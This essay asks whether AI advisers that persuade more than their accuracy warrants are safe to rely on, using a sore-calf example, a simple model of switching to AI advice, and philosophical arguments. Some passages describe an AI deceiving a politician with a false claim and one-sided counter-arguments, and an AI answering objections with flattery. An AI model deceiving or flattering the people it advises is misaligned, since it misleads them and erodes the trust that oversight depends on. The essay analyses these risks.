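# Persuasive but unreliable AI, and why comparing it with people does not settle whether to rely on it

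## The argument that AI is either trustworthy or no worse than people

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise a very large number of people. Most of the advice comes from chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply to what a user types. People ask these chatbots about health, law, money and politics, and many act on the answers. Whether they should depends partly on how often the answers are true and how strongly they persuade readers. An AI can be good at persuading people without being equally good at giving true answers. It is persuasive but unreliable when it influences people more than its accuracy warrants.

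According to a common defence of relying on AI, this problem is small because human advisers have never been perfect either. On this view, people should listen to an AI if it is good, and they lose little if it is mediocre, because they have always had mediocre advisers.

An everyday case helps test that thought. A man of fifty has had a sore, slightly swollen calf since a long flight. He may have a pulled muscle, which needs rest, or a clot in a deep vein, which needs a scan the same day because a piece of it can travel to the lungs. He can see a doctor, ask his brother-in-law, or describe the leg to a chatbot.

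### Four terms

Reliability is how often what an adviser says is true, on the questions people actually ask it. The choice of questions matters because a chatbot might do well on an examination question that lists the swelling, the flight and the patient's history, but badly on a message that reads "my leg hurts, did I overdo it at the gym?"

Persuasiveness is how far an adviser moves people towards its claims, whether or not those claims are true. If the man was about to go to a clinic but stays at home after reading four calm paragraphs about muscle strain, the answer was persuasive, though only a scan could establish whether it was correct.

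A human baseline is people's performance on a task, used as the standard an AI must meet on that task. A human-baseline argument is the claim that an AI is acceptable because it errs no more than people do.

Calibrated reliance means following the AI more when it is more likely to be right. The man does not need medical training for this, but he does need some sign of how accurate the AI is likely to be, such as an admission of doubt or a good record on similar questions. Models often fail to admit doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual ways of training and testing models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so models produce plausible but false statements when they should say "I don't know". A record can also be hard to establish. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that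 in many areas of reasoning it is hard to say what counts as good work, which makes the tools hard to assess and could lead people to trust them too much or too little. The man would trust the chatbot too little if, for example, it recommended a scan and he dismissed the advice.

### The dilemma and its missing premise

Writers who defend AI advice tend to give one half of the argument or the other. Put together, the halves make a dilemma, and what follows is a reconstruction that no single author should have to answer for:

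1. An AI adviser is either trustworthy (reliable enough that following it is sensible) or no worse than the human advisers people already use.
2. If it is trustworthy, people lose nothing by relying on it.
3. If it is no worse than human advisers, people again lose nothing, since they already live with advisers who have those faults.
4. Therefore people lose nothing by relying on it.

The form is valid, so any fault must lie in the premises. Premise 1 leaves out a possibility, namely an AI that is less reliable than people. A defender will probably answer that people would soon notice such an AI and stop listening. Premise 3 has a gap of its own. "No worse" ordinarily means that the AI errs no more often, and from this the premise moves to the claim that it does no more harm. Both the defender's answer and the move inside premise 3 draw on something the argument does not state:

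*An unreliable adviser will have no more influence than a human adviser of equal reliability.*

Suppose the chatbot and the brother-in-law mistake clots for strains equally often. When his brother-in-law says it is a strain, the man thanks him and goes to the clinic anyway. When the chatbot says so, it immediately lists the signs of a strain and explains why the flight is probably a coincidence, and the man stays home. The same error rate can therefore lead to different outcomes, because he is more likely to act on the chatbot's answer. Persuasiveness can also help. If the chatbot had told him to get a scan, its fluency might have overcome his reluctance to go. Whether persuasiveness does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is right, and on how often people adopt its answer when it is right and when it is wrong, so an equal error rate does not settle the question.

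The missing premise has some plausibility. People do discount advice, and they know a good deal about human advisers that helps them do it. The man knows, for example, that his brother-in-law sells kitchens. But people may be worse at judging how much to discount a chatbot's advice.

### Who makes the argument

Tom Stafford's December 2025 essay *Language models are persuasive* comes closest to openly defending the missing premise. Stafford, a cognitive scientist, was writing about two experiments in which chatbots shifted people's political attitudes, and he found it reassuring that they did so mainly through evidence and argument. He answers the worry that the evidence might be false by saying that if models sacrifice accuracy for persuasion, "people will learn not to trust them", and the models will gradually become less persuasive. He asks readers to imagine the same alarm about books,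 which authors have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years. Societies have also had long practice with pundits and spin doctors.

Stafford allows that persuasion against the facts may work for a time. This is a large concession, because the dilemma holds only if influence matches reliability now, while the man is deciding about his leg, and Stafford's claim is about the level of influence that remains once people have found the errors. People also need feedback to learn. A patient may discover within days that a diagnosis was wrong, but someone who asked a chatbot whether to move a pension into shares may wait twenty years to find out, and even then will not know how much to blame the advice.

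A more ambitious version of the argument covers large questions of policy and strategy. People already defer on these to a few admired human thinkers, all of whom have biases. If developers could build an AI about twice as good at this work as the best of those thinkers, and safer to take advice from, we would be strictly better off deferring to it instead. We could then ask it how far to go with its successors. Supporters of this view want the AI to earn trust through performance that others can verify, not through authority or charm, and they expect most people to come round slowly.

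This is hard to fault as a conditional, but it rests on the first half of the dilemma, that AI is trustworthy. That is hard to show because questions of strategy seldom have answers that anyone can look up, though forecasting records would help with some of them. People who argue for AI strategists also often complain that the best-known human commentators owe their following more to marketing than to analysis. If they are right, influence doesn't depend on reliability among people, and it would be odd to assume that it will among machines.

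Others defend the claim that AI is no worse than people by comparing it with human advisers. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 online essay, is about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It describes a politician whose AI gives excellent advice for a long time, then falsely reports that a trusted aide is working against the politician. Because the earlier advice paid off, the politician has a strong incentive to believe the report. Someone sceptical of this danger can ask what an AI could talk a politician into that a human adviser could not. The sceptic's argument is that technical advisers to governments already overstate the threats that their own fields study, and some have political leanings. Politicians trust some of these advisers too much and others too little, and democracies have survived this.

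It is a fair question, though even a sceptic should grant exceptions. An AI might be far better than any human at persuading, or decisions might become so difficult that politicians can no longer follow the reasoning and have to defer. Even without these exceptions, relying on an AI can weaken the checks that politicians make on advice. A minister with human advisers still does much of the checking in person, by asking what the adviser wants and who disagrees. An AI assistant that summarises the documents and selects the counter-arguments takes over part of that work. In the essay's story, the politician asks for the evidence against the claim, and the AI supplies the weakest counter-arguments available. The story assumes an AI that is trying to deceive, but an honest mistake by an AI adviser with a good record would get past the politician in the same way.

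### What developers have said

AI companies have publicly compared their products with people, usually with qualifications. At a conference on bank regulation in July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT was, most of the time, "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). He then said that he did not want to entrust his "medical fate to ChatGPT with no human doctor in the loop", but he gave no argument for this and wondered aloud whether he was a dinosaur. Later in the conversation he worried about young people who feel unable to make any decision without consulting ChatGPT, which seemed bad to him even if the advice was great. He also said that in much of the developing world the alternative to a chatbot doctor is "nothing at all".

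In 2025 OpenAI also reported that its models GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' written answers on HealthBench, its own test of medical conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* included OpenAI's caution that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff, scored 59.0 on this test and the physicians scored 43.7, according to Becker's' *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The human baseline was generous, because the physicians had unlimited time and internet access, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported.

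These are points on a marking scheme, so 59.0 does not mean that the AI was right 59% of the time. OpenAI also built the test it used to compare its own models with doctors. About a third of the cases came from physicians trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times more often than their natural share. Those choices probably made the test harder for the AI, so they are no reason to dismiss the result, but they do mean that nobody can use it to work out how often the chatbot would mislead a man with a sore calf.

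### What the argument gets right

People make errors too. A doctor at the end of a long shift can mistake a blood clot for a muscle strain. Someone who rejects the chatbot because it sometimes makes that error, but accepts the same error from doctors, is applying a double standard and should explain why. Perfection is a useless standard because no adviser could meet it. And where Altman's remark about poorer countries applies, rejecting the chatbot for its faults may leave the patient to guess.

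So the fact that an AI makes mistakes is alone a poor objection to using it. A better objection would show that its mistakes are more frequent, more serious, more readily believed or harder to catch than those of the alternative.

### Four comparisons in one

The claim that AI is "no worse than people" involves at least four comparisons, and an AI can do well on one and badly on another.

Whether an AI does better than people depends on which people it is compared with. The doctors in OpenAI's test had all the time they wanted, but the man's own doctor may have ten minutes, and his brother-in-law has no training. An AI that does better than the brother-in-law may still do worse than the local clinic. The choice of AI matters just as much. According to Becker's, the ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on the same test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and xAI's Grok 4.2 36.1, so the results against the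 same physicians ranged from a clear win to a clear loss.

An AI's score depends on which questions it was asked. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 cases in which the AI must write the next reply to a clinician, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. Clinicians know which details matter, whereas a patient asking about his calf may not think to mention a recent flight. Results also change with the kind of work. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tested AI systems on tasks in electronic health records. The best model then tested, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of them on a single attempt and fewer than a third on all three of three attempts. The best of the other models scored 43.6% on diagnosis and 23.5% on planning treatment. Newer models have appeared since, but a gap that large between two parts of the same job is a reason not to assume that a score on one kind of question applies to another.

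*With how much influence?* The missing premise matters here. An AI's influence depends partly on its reach. Patel, a doctor who writes the newsletter *AI-Rx*, says 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. A fault in a widely used model can affect everyone who asks a similar question, whereas a doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. Influence also depends on how persuasive each answer is. When OpenAI announced that physicians had rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers written by physicians, Patel suspected that the ratings reflected good communication more than good clinical reasoning. That is one doctor's opinion, but the criteria did include clarity and completeness as well as accuracy. To the extent that an AI outscores doctors by being clearer, its higher rating is also a reason to expect patients to believe it when its diagnosis is wrong.

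Whether to rely on advice also depends on how likely someone is to catch an error in it. A doctor works among colleagues and keeps records that the next doctor will read. With a chatbot, the checking falls mostly to the user, and the natural way to check is to object. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at the Boston Consulting Group objected to AI answers they believed were wrong. The harder they pushed, the more the AI tried to persuade them, including with flattery, when it should have corrected itself. The man with the sore calf would first have to suspect a mistake, and a fluent, reasonable-sounding answer gives him little reason to.

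## When advice lowers accuracy: a simple model

This model uses made-up numbers to illustrate how two advisers with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm. It covers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sore calf needs a scan today, and assumes that a person forms an answer, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final choice.

### The formula

Suppose a hundred people with sore calves face that question. On their own, 70 of them would answer it correctly, so a person's accuracy alone, *h*, is 0.70. The AI gives the correct answer in 60 of the hundred cases, so its accuracy, *a*, is 0.60. The outcome also depends on how far the two sets of correct answers overlap. Say the cases divide as follows:

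| Who is right before the advice | Share of cases | When the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.45 | Always |
| Only the AI | *b* = 0.15 | If the person switches |
| Only the person | *c* = 0.25 | If the person does not switch |
| Neither | 0.15 | Never |

The person's 0.70 is 0.45 + 0.25, and the AI's 0.60 is 0.45 + 0.15. The shared 0.45 cancels in the difference, so *a* − *h* = *b* − *c*.

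If people keep every answer that the AI confirms, advice matters only where the two disagree. The switch rate is how often a person who disagrees with the AI adopts its answer. It needs two values, *r* for cases where the AI is right and *w* for cases where it is wrong. People then gain a fraction *r* of the cases in *b* and lose a fraction *w* of the cases in *c*:

**assisted accuracy = *h* + *b*·*r* − *c*·*w***

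*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls *r* "relative AI-reliance" and 1 − *w* "relative self-reliance". Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula, but assumes for simplicity that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. With the accuracies above, that would fix *b* at 0.18 and *c* at 0.28. The version here doesn't need that assumption, which is useful because the person and the AI will often both get a hard case wrong.

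The assumption about agreed answers is roughly true of clinicians. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In those counts, clinicians abandoned their diagnosis in 0.2% to 14% of the cases where the AI agreed with it, depending on the study. The figure was about 5% or less in six of the seven studies.

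### Equal accuracy, unequal influence

Suppose the hundred people can consult either a brother-in-law or a chatbot. Both are right 60% of the time and make their mistakes on the same cases. When people disagree with the brother-in-law, they adopt his answer a fifth of the time, whether he is right or wrong, so *r* = *w* = 0.2 and assisted accuracy is 0.70 + 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.68. The chatbot is more convincing, so they adopt its answer in four fifths of disagreements. With *r* = *w* = 0.8, assisted accuracy is 0.70 + 0.12 − 0.20 = 0.62.

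The group gets two fewer answers right with the brother-in-law's advice and eight fewer with the chatbot's. When the two switch rates both equal *s*, the formula simplifies to *h* + *s*(*a* − *h*), so any loss is proportional to *s*. An AI that is as accurate as a human adviser but four times as persuasive causes four times the loss. Premise 3 of the dilemma, that people lose nothing if the AI is no worse than their human advisers, therefore fails here even though the error rates are identical.

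Persuasiveness multiplies benefits in the same way. If both advisers were right 80% of the time, the brother-in-law would raise accuracy to 0.72 and the chatbot would raise it to 0.78, so people would be better off if the brother-in-law were more persuasive.

Equal switch rates describe someone who cannot tell good advice from bad. This case is extreme but perhaps not unrealistic. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, people switched to a poor AI's answer about as often as to a good one's when nobody had told them how good the AI was. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed advice with explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

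A person who can tell right advice from wrong does much better. With *r* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.2, the AI that is right 60% of the time raises the person's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77, even though it is less accurate than the person. Advice helps whenever *b*·*r* is greater than *c*·*w*, which in this example means that people must adopt the AI's right answers more than 1.67 times as readily as its wrong ones. With the same two error rates, accuracy could range from 0.45, if the person accepted all of the wrong corrections and none of the right ones, to 0.85, if they did the reverse.

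### Falling below both parties

With equal switch rates, the result always lies between *h* and *a*. A person with the AI can do worse than both the person alone and the AI alone, but in this model only if *w* is greater than *r*, that is, if people adopt the AI's wrong answers more readily than its right ones.

To prove this, suppose instead that *w* is no greater than *r*. Replacing *w* with *r* in the formula can then only increase the amount subtracted, so

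*h* + *b*·*r* − *c*·*w* ≥ *h* + *r*(*b* − *c*) = (1 − *r*)·*h* + *r*·*a*.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of *h* and *a*, so it cannot be lower than both. Assisted accuracy is at least as high as the right-hand side, so it cannot be lower than both either.

When *w* is greater than *r*, advice can lower accuracy substantially. With *r* = 0.4, *w* = 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, assisted accuracy is 0.70 + 0.06 − 0.20 = 0.56. These people would have been more accurate if they had either always ignored the AI or always followed it.

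Advice can lower people's accuracy even when the AI is more accurate than they are. Let *h* = 0.70 and *a* = 0.75, with *b* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.15, so that the AI is right in most disagreements. If *r* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.8, people's accuracy with advice is 0.70 + 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.68, down from 0.70 without it.

Having *w* above *r* is necessary but not sufficient for accuracy with advice to fall below both the person's and the AI's own accuracy. That happens exactly when *c*/*b* lies between *r*/*w* and (1 − *r*)/(1 − *w*). In the last example, *c*/*b* is 0.75 and the limits are 0.625 and 2.5. Below the lower limit, the AI is right in so many of the disagreements that even badly chosen switching raises the person's accuracy. Above the upper limit, the AI is so much less accurate than the person that the person's final answers are still more accurate than the AI's.

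People may adopt wrong answers more readily than right ones because the wrong answers are more welcome. A man who suspects a clot is glad to read that he has strained a muscle, while a man who suspects a strain is less glad to read that he should go to the hospital. Tone could have the same effect if the AI hedges its correct answers but not its mistakes.

In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, *r* was always higher than *w*, and no group's accuracy fell below that of both parties. Across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its right answers 34% of the time and its wrong ones 20% of the time. This is some evidence that falling below both parties in this way is uncommon. But the AIs in those ten datasets gave only a verdict or a probability, sometimes with a level of confidence, and did not argue for it in prose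 as a chatbot does.

The same algebra covers the outcome designers hope for, in which a person with an AI is more accurate than either alone. Campagner and colleagues prove that, if people never change an answer the AI agrees with, this happens exactly when two conditions hold. When people switch to the AI's answer, they must correct a mistake more often than they abandon a correct answer. When they keep their own answer despite the AI's disagreement, they must be right more often than wrong. In three of the seven studies, the combination was more accurate than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they kept their own answer against its advice.

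### When people describe the problem badly

Advice can also lower accuracy when the two switch rates are equal. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on well-written test questions, but only 55% of the time on the messages people actually send, which leave out details such as the flight. The lower figure is the correct value of *a* in the formula. With *h* = 0.70 and *r* = *w* = 0.6, assisted accuracy is 0.70 + 0.6 × (0.55 − 0.70) = 0.61.

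An accuracy of 0.61 is below that of the person alone (0.70) and far below that of the AI alone (0.90). Someone who had seen only the test score would have predicted 0.82. The result is consistent with the proof above, since 0.61 is still higher than the AI's accuracy in use, but tests on complete, tidy cases don't measure that accuracy. Falling below both parties in this way seems easier to do by accident, because people don't have to favour wrong answers, only to trust the AI as much as its test score would justify.

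The drop from 0.90 to 0.55 is invented, but models do lose a lot of accuracy when they have to find out the facts themselves. *Hx2Dx* (2026) tested models on diagnosis in two ways, once with the complete case and once in a consultation where they had to draw out the evidence. Every model did worse in the consultation. The two with the smallest drops lost about 25 percentage points, and one of these, GLM 5.3 Flash, fell from 79.7% to about 54%. Some of the gap comes from the test's design, since the complete cases included results of investigations that may themselves point to the diagnosis.

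The user is only partly responsible for this. *InteractComp* (2025) gave AI search systems deliberately ambiguous queries. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, answered 67.9% correctly when it had the missing context and 25.7% when it had to ask for it. Part of the problem was that it asked too few questions. In a separate test, its accuracy doubled from 20% to 40% when the researchers made it ask eight. Newer models may ask more, but the difference between having the context and having to ask for it still matters for the man with the painful calf. A doctor who hears "my leg hurts" will ask about recent travel, and a chatbot that does not ask may give advice that would be good for a different case.

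### What the model leaves out

The formula doesn't account for how harmful each error is. This is a serious omission in the example, because a missed clot can kill, whereas a needless scan takes up an afternoon. An AI that was less accurate overall but erred towards recommending scans could be the better adviser.

The model also holds *h*, *r* and *w* fixed. Over months, people may learn when to distrust an AI, which would lower *w*, or lose some of their own skill by relying on it, which would lower *h*. A switch rate also fits poorly for the many people who consult a chatbot before forming a view, because they have no answer of their own to switch from.

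The model leaves out two other things that need more attention. Each party can answer only yes or no, although real advisers can say how sure they are. The model also includes just one person and one adviser, and in practice people can ask several advisers.

### Why stated confidence is not enough

If people follow the AI in the wrong cases, it seems natural to have both the person and the AI state a probability and to give more weight to whichever is more certain. For this to work, the probabilities should at least be calibrated. A doctor's estimates are calibrated if 60% of the patients to whom she gives a 60% chance of a clot have one, and the same holds for every other probability she gives.

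Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that calibration does not make a combining rule safe. A small example, built by the method of their proof, shows why. Twelve patients come to an imaginary clinic, where only patients with both leg swelling and a history of travel have clots. The doctor examines the leg but never asks about travel, while the AI knows about the travel but not the swelling.

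| Patients | Number | Clot? | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling and a recent flight | 3 | Yes | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Swelling, no flight | 2 | No | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| A recent flight, no swelling | 7 | No | 0% | 30% | 15% |

Both sets of estimates are calibrated. Three of the five patients with swelling have clots, and so do three of the ten who flew. If each party answers "clot" when its estimate is above 50%, the doctor gets ten patients right and the AI gets nine. The average of the two estimates is never above 50%, so a rule that uses it misses all three clots and also gets nine patients right. Following the more confident party, the one whose estimate is further from 50%, gives the same result.

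If we add twelve patients with a different complaint, for whom the doctor and the AI swap kinds of information, each party alone is right about 19 of the 24 patients, but each rule is right about only 18. With the doctor as the person in the earlier formula, averaging adopts the AI's answer in two of the five disagreements where the AI is right and in three of the five where it is wrong. So *w* is greater than *r*, even though the rule looks sensible and both judges are honest.

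The two estimates do not determine the answer. Answering "clot" whenever they are 60% and 30% would work perfectly in this clinic, but it is easy to construct another, with equally well calibrated judges, in which every patient with that pair of estimates is free of clots. The doctor's 60% is calibrated on its own, because three of her five patients with swelling have clots. It stops being calibrated once the AI's estimate is also known, because the true rate is then 100% for those three patients and 0% for the other two.

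The theorem makes this general. It covers yes-or-no questions on which two or more judges give calibrated probabilities. A rule uses only those probabilities to choose an answer, and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is right at least as often as the *least* accurate judge. Although that is a low bar, they show that every reliable rule amounts to always following the same judge. Averaging, majority voting and deferring to the most confident judge are therefore all unreliable in this sense.

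The one exception is a calibrated judge who is completely certain. No further information can change an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%, so following it is always safe, but this is not true of an estimate of 95%. One party can therefore decide while the other overrides only obvious mistakes.

The result shows that every rule that really combines the judges fails in some situation, but not how often such failures occur in practice. It also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the score were the squared distance between the estimate and the truth, averaging would never do worse than the worst judge. A doctor also doesn't have to follow a fixed rule. She can ask the AI why it put the risk at 30%, learn about the flight and think again. That would solve the problem in this clinic, but it also gives a persuasive AI a chance to talk her into a wrong answer.

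A rule lacks information about how the judges' answers are related. Peng and colleagues note that methods that combine judges successfully either learn this from past cases or rely on judges who err independently. Learning it can be difficult. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that decide, case by case, whether the person or the AI should answer. Such a system must identify the cases in which each is better. That gets harder as the person becomes more expert, and the system cannot fully do it if the person relies on information it never receives, such as what the doctor felt when she pressed on the calf.

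### Shared errors

The other condition is independence, which is the biggest difference between many people asking one AI and many people asking one another. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of advisers becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided that each is right more often than not and they make their errors independently. With 101 independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the 101 advisers are instead copies of one adviser with the same accuracy, they all fail together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time.

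A hospital board or an electorate that replaced the 101 people with the copies would lose 38 percentage points of accuracy, even though each copy is no worse than an independent adviser. It would also lose disagreement as a warning sign. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a panel that is unanimously wrong looks exactly like one that is unanimously right. Five independent advisers of this quality would all be wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 40% for five copies.

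Asking models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

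Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed this kind of overlap as a number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, they are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. The formula gives *k* when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the models are identical. Nine models from seven companies, judging whether one sentence followed from another, had an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, 101 models would be worth only about 2.5. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People share errors too, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that panels of people on the same tasks have roughly twice as many independent votes, although the estimate treats the human judges as interchangeable.

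Copies of a single model do even worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Shared errors also affect the switch rates, because people reasonably treat agreement as evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AIs. When a team had started with the right answer, the AIs misled it only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both gave the same wrong answer. Someone who doubts a chatbot's verdict on his calf may well ask a second chatbot, and if both make the same error, checking makes him more likely to follow the wrong advice.

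## Philosophical arguments about persuasive and unreliable sources

The formula for assisted accuracy counts right and wrong answers, so it treats every true belief as a success. Philosophers who study knowledge also ask whether a person has good grounds for a belief. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, warns that highly persuasive AI could weaken the grounds for many beliefs, including true ones.

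### When being persuaded stops being evidence

Most people treat a convincing argument as a sign that its conclusion is true. That is reasonable as long as truths are easier to argue for than falsehoods. The paper's reasons for thinking that this could change fit into five steps, of which 3 and 4 are a reconstruction:

1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than people.
2. Because of technical problems in training, it may well not be reliably truthful.
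3. An AI of this kind can make false claims about as convincing as true ones.
4. If its arguments are common and hard to tell from other arguments, finding an argument convincing is only weak evidence for its conclusion.
5. People therefore lose much of their justification for beliefs they form through argument.

The paper calls this loss "pervasive undercutting defeat". An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop treating something as evidence for a conclusion, without itself showing the conclusion to be false. Suppose the man with the sore calf has a scan that shows a clot. A second scan showing no clot would be evidence against the diagnosis. If the clinic instead admits that it mixed up two patients' scans, he has learned nothing new about his leg, but the first scan is no longer evidence of a clot. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes a computer model of reasoning, more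 formally defines an undercutting defeater for an inference from P to Q as a reason to reject the claim that P would not be true unless Q were. Here P is "this argument convinces me" and Q is "its conclusion is true". If an AI can argue convincingly for anything, P could easily be true without Q.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that arguments for it convince people 60% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. A convinced person should then be 75% confident in the claim, because 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Now suppose an AI writes the arguments and convinces people 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. A convinced person should then be only about 51% confident, barely more than the 50% they started with.

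The loss also affects arguments written by people. If the AI wrote a tenth of all arguments and readers could not tell which, a convinced reader should be about 70% confident. If it wrote half, that confidence should fall to 58%, even when the argument came from a careful human author.

These figures assume that the AI argues for true and false claims equally often. An AI might instead argue only for answers it had worked out itself. If it got 80% of them right, and argued equally well for its right and wrong answers, a reader should be 80% confident in whatever it argued for. She should be just as confident if she found the argument unconvincing, because her only evidence is the AI's record.

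The argument therefore depends heavily on step 2. A critic can reply that an AI able to out-argue every expert would probably also know more than the experts. Even if it did, it might not give the right answer if its training rewarded answers that people liked.

The argument is about what people are entitled to believe, and doesn't predict that they will become more cautious. *on self deception*, an online essay, gives the example of someone who uses an AI to look for evidence for Zoroastrianism. If this person knows that the AI would find compelling evidence whether or not the religion were true, finding it shouldn't change their beliefs about the religion. But a person who underestimates the AI lacks this defeater, and will be convinced because the evidence is better than they expected.

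*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* adds that such systems could make motivated reasoning worse. For example, a man who doesn't want to go to the hospital with an injured leg can ask a chatbot why it is probably fine. People have always looked for reasons to believe what suits them, but they sometimes failed when they had to find those reasons themselves.

### Does the argument prove too much?

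Lawyers argue for whichever side hires them, and advertisers and politicians have long made weak claims attractive. If belief were undercut simply because people can argue skillfully for falsehoods, nobody would ever have been justified in believing anything because of an argument. That is absurd, so anyone who defends the undercutting argument has to explain what AI would change.

Greater persuasive power does not by itself make being convinced weaker evidence that a claim is true. If a persuader's success rate doubles from 30% to 60% for true claims and from 10% to 20% for false ones, being convinced is as strong evidence as before, because true claims still succeed three times as often. But no success rate can exceed 100%, so once false claims succeed more than a third of the time, true claims can no longer succeed three times as often, and being convinced becomes weaker evidence. Human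 persuaders rarely get near that limit, but an AI far more persuasive than any human might.

*Believe Me*, a newsletter essay, describes an experiment in which AI systems beat elite debaters and professional fundraisers at changing people's minds. The humans matched the AI only when the researchers limited its answers to human length and speed. This gives some support to step 1 but less to step 3, because an AI can beat people at persuasion even if truths are much easier for it to argue for than falsehoods.

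Another difference is that people can usually recognise human persuasion. They know what an advertisement is, and they can discount a salesman's claims while still trusting a friend's. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, draws on a theory from marketing research that people become more critical once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. He suggests that a chatbot may not trigger this reaction, because it is presented as an assistant and has no visible motive.

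Labeling AI arguments might help. In the debates studied in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. If everyone could identify AI arguments, the doubt would apply only to those arguments. But readers would then discount the AI's good arguments along with its bad ones, and a label is easily lost when someone pastes the text into an email.

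The argument is also weaker where readers can check the reasoning. Someone who has followed every line of a short proof can rely on the proof itself and does not need to treat feeling convinced as evidence. But arguments about medicine, money or politics usually rest on facts that the reader cannot check and on the assumption that the author left out nothing important. The man can follow all four paragraphs about muscle strain and still be unable to tell what is missing.

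So human rhetoric narrows the argument without refuting it. The argument applies to claims that readers cannot check, in a world where AI arguments are common, hard to identify and nearly as convincing when wrong as when right.

### How a layperson chooses between experts

People who cannot judge an argument can still try to judge whoever is making it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, whether either has an interest in the outcome, and how often each has been right before.

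Goldman saw weaknesses in some of these kinds of evidence. A quick, smooth reply may come from skill in debate rather than knowledge of the subject. Agreement among many experts adds little if most of them are repeating what one person said. A track record is more useful, because a layperson can often check a prediction that only an expert could have made. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

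A chatbot's performance in debate is almost useless as evidence of its reliability, since it will produce a fluent reply to almost any objection. Agreement among chatbots is weak evidence because they share so many errors. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a credential is a test score, often published by the company that sells it. That company's commercial interests may not be visible in the conversation.

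Track records are the exception, because researchers can put thousands of questions to the same model and count its mistakes. Nobody will test the man's brother-in-law that way, so in principle people could know far more about a chatbot's reliability than about most human advisers'. In practice, the test questions have to resemble the ones people really ask, and somebody has to repeat the test whenever the company changes the model.

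Most people don't look up an AI's test results before asking it about a sore leg, so they rely on more immediate cues. Maynard calls several of these cues "honest non-signals" when they come from an AI, because they are real features of the system but don't carry the information they would in a person. People have to know a subject fairly well to explain it fluently, whereas a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. Warmth takes a busy doctor time and attention, so it is some evidence that she cares about the patient, but a chatbot is warm to everyone without any such effort. A good doctor also says when a question is outside her specialty, and Maynard argues that models do not naturally mark the limits of their knowledge in this way.

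A doctor who gives careless advice may lose her reputation or her licence. A chatbot that does the same loses nothing, although its maker may lose customers or a lawsuit. That risk gives the company a reason to reduce errors across millions of conversations, but it doesn't make the chatbot take more care over any one answer.

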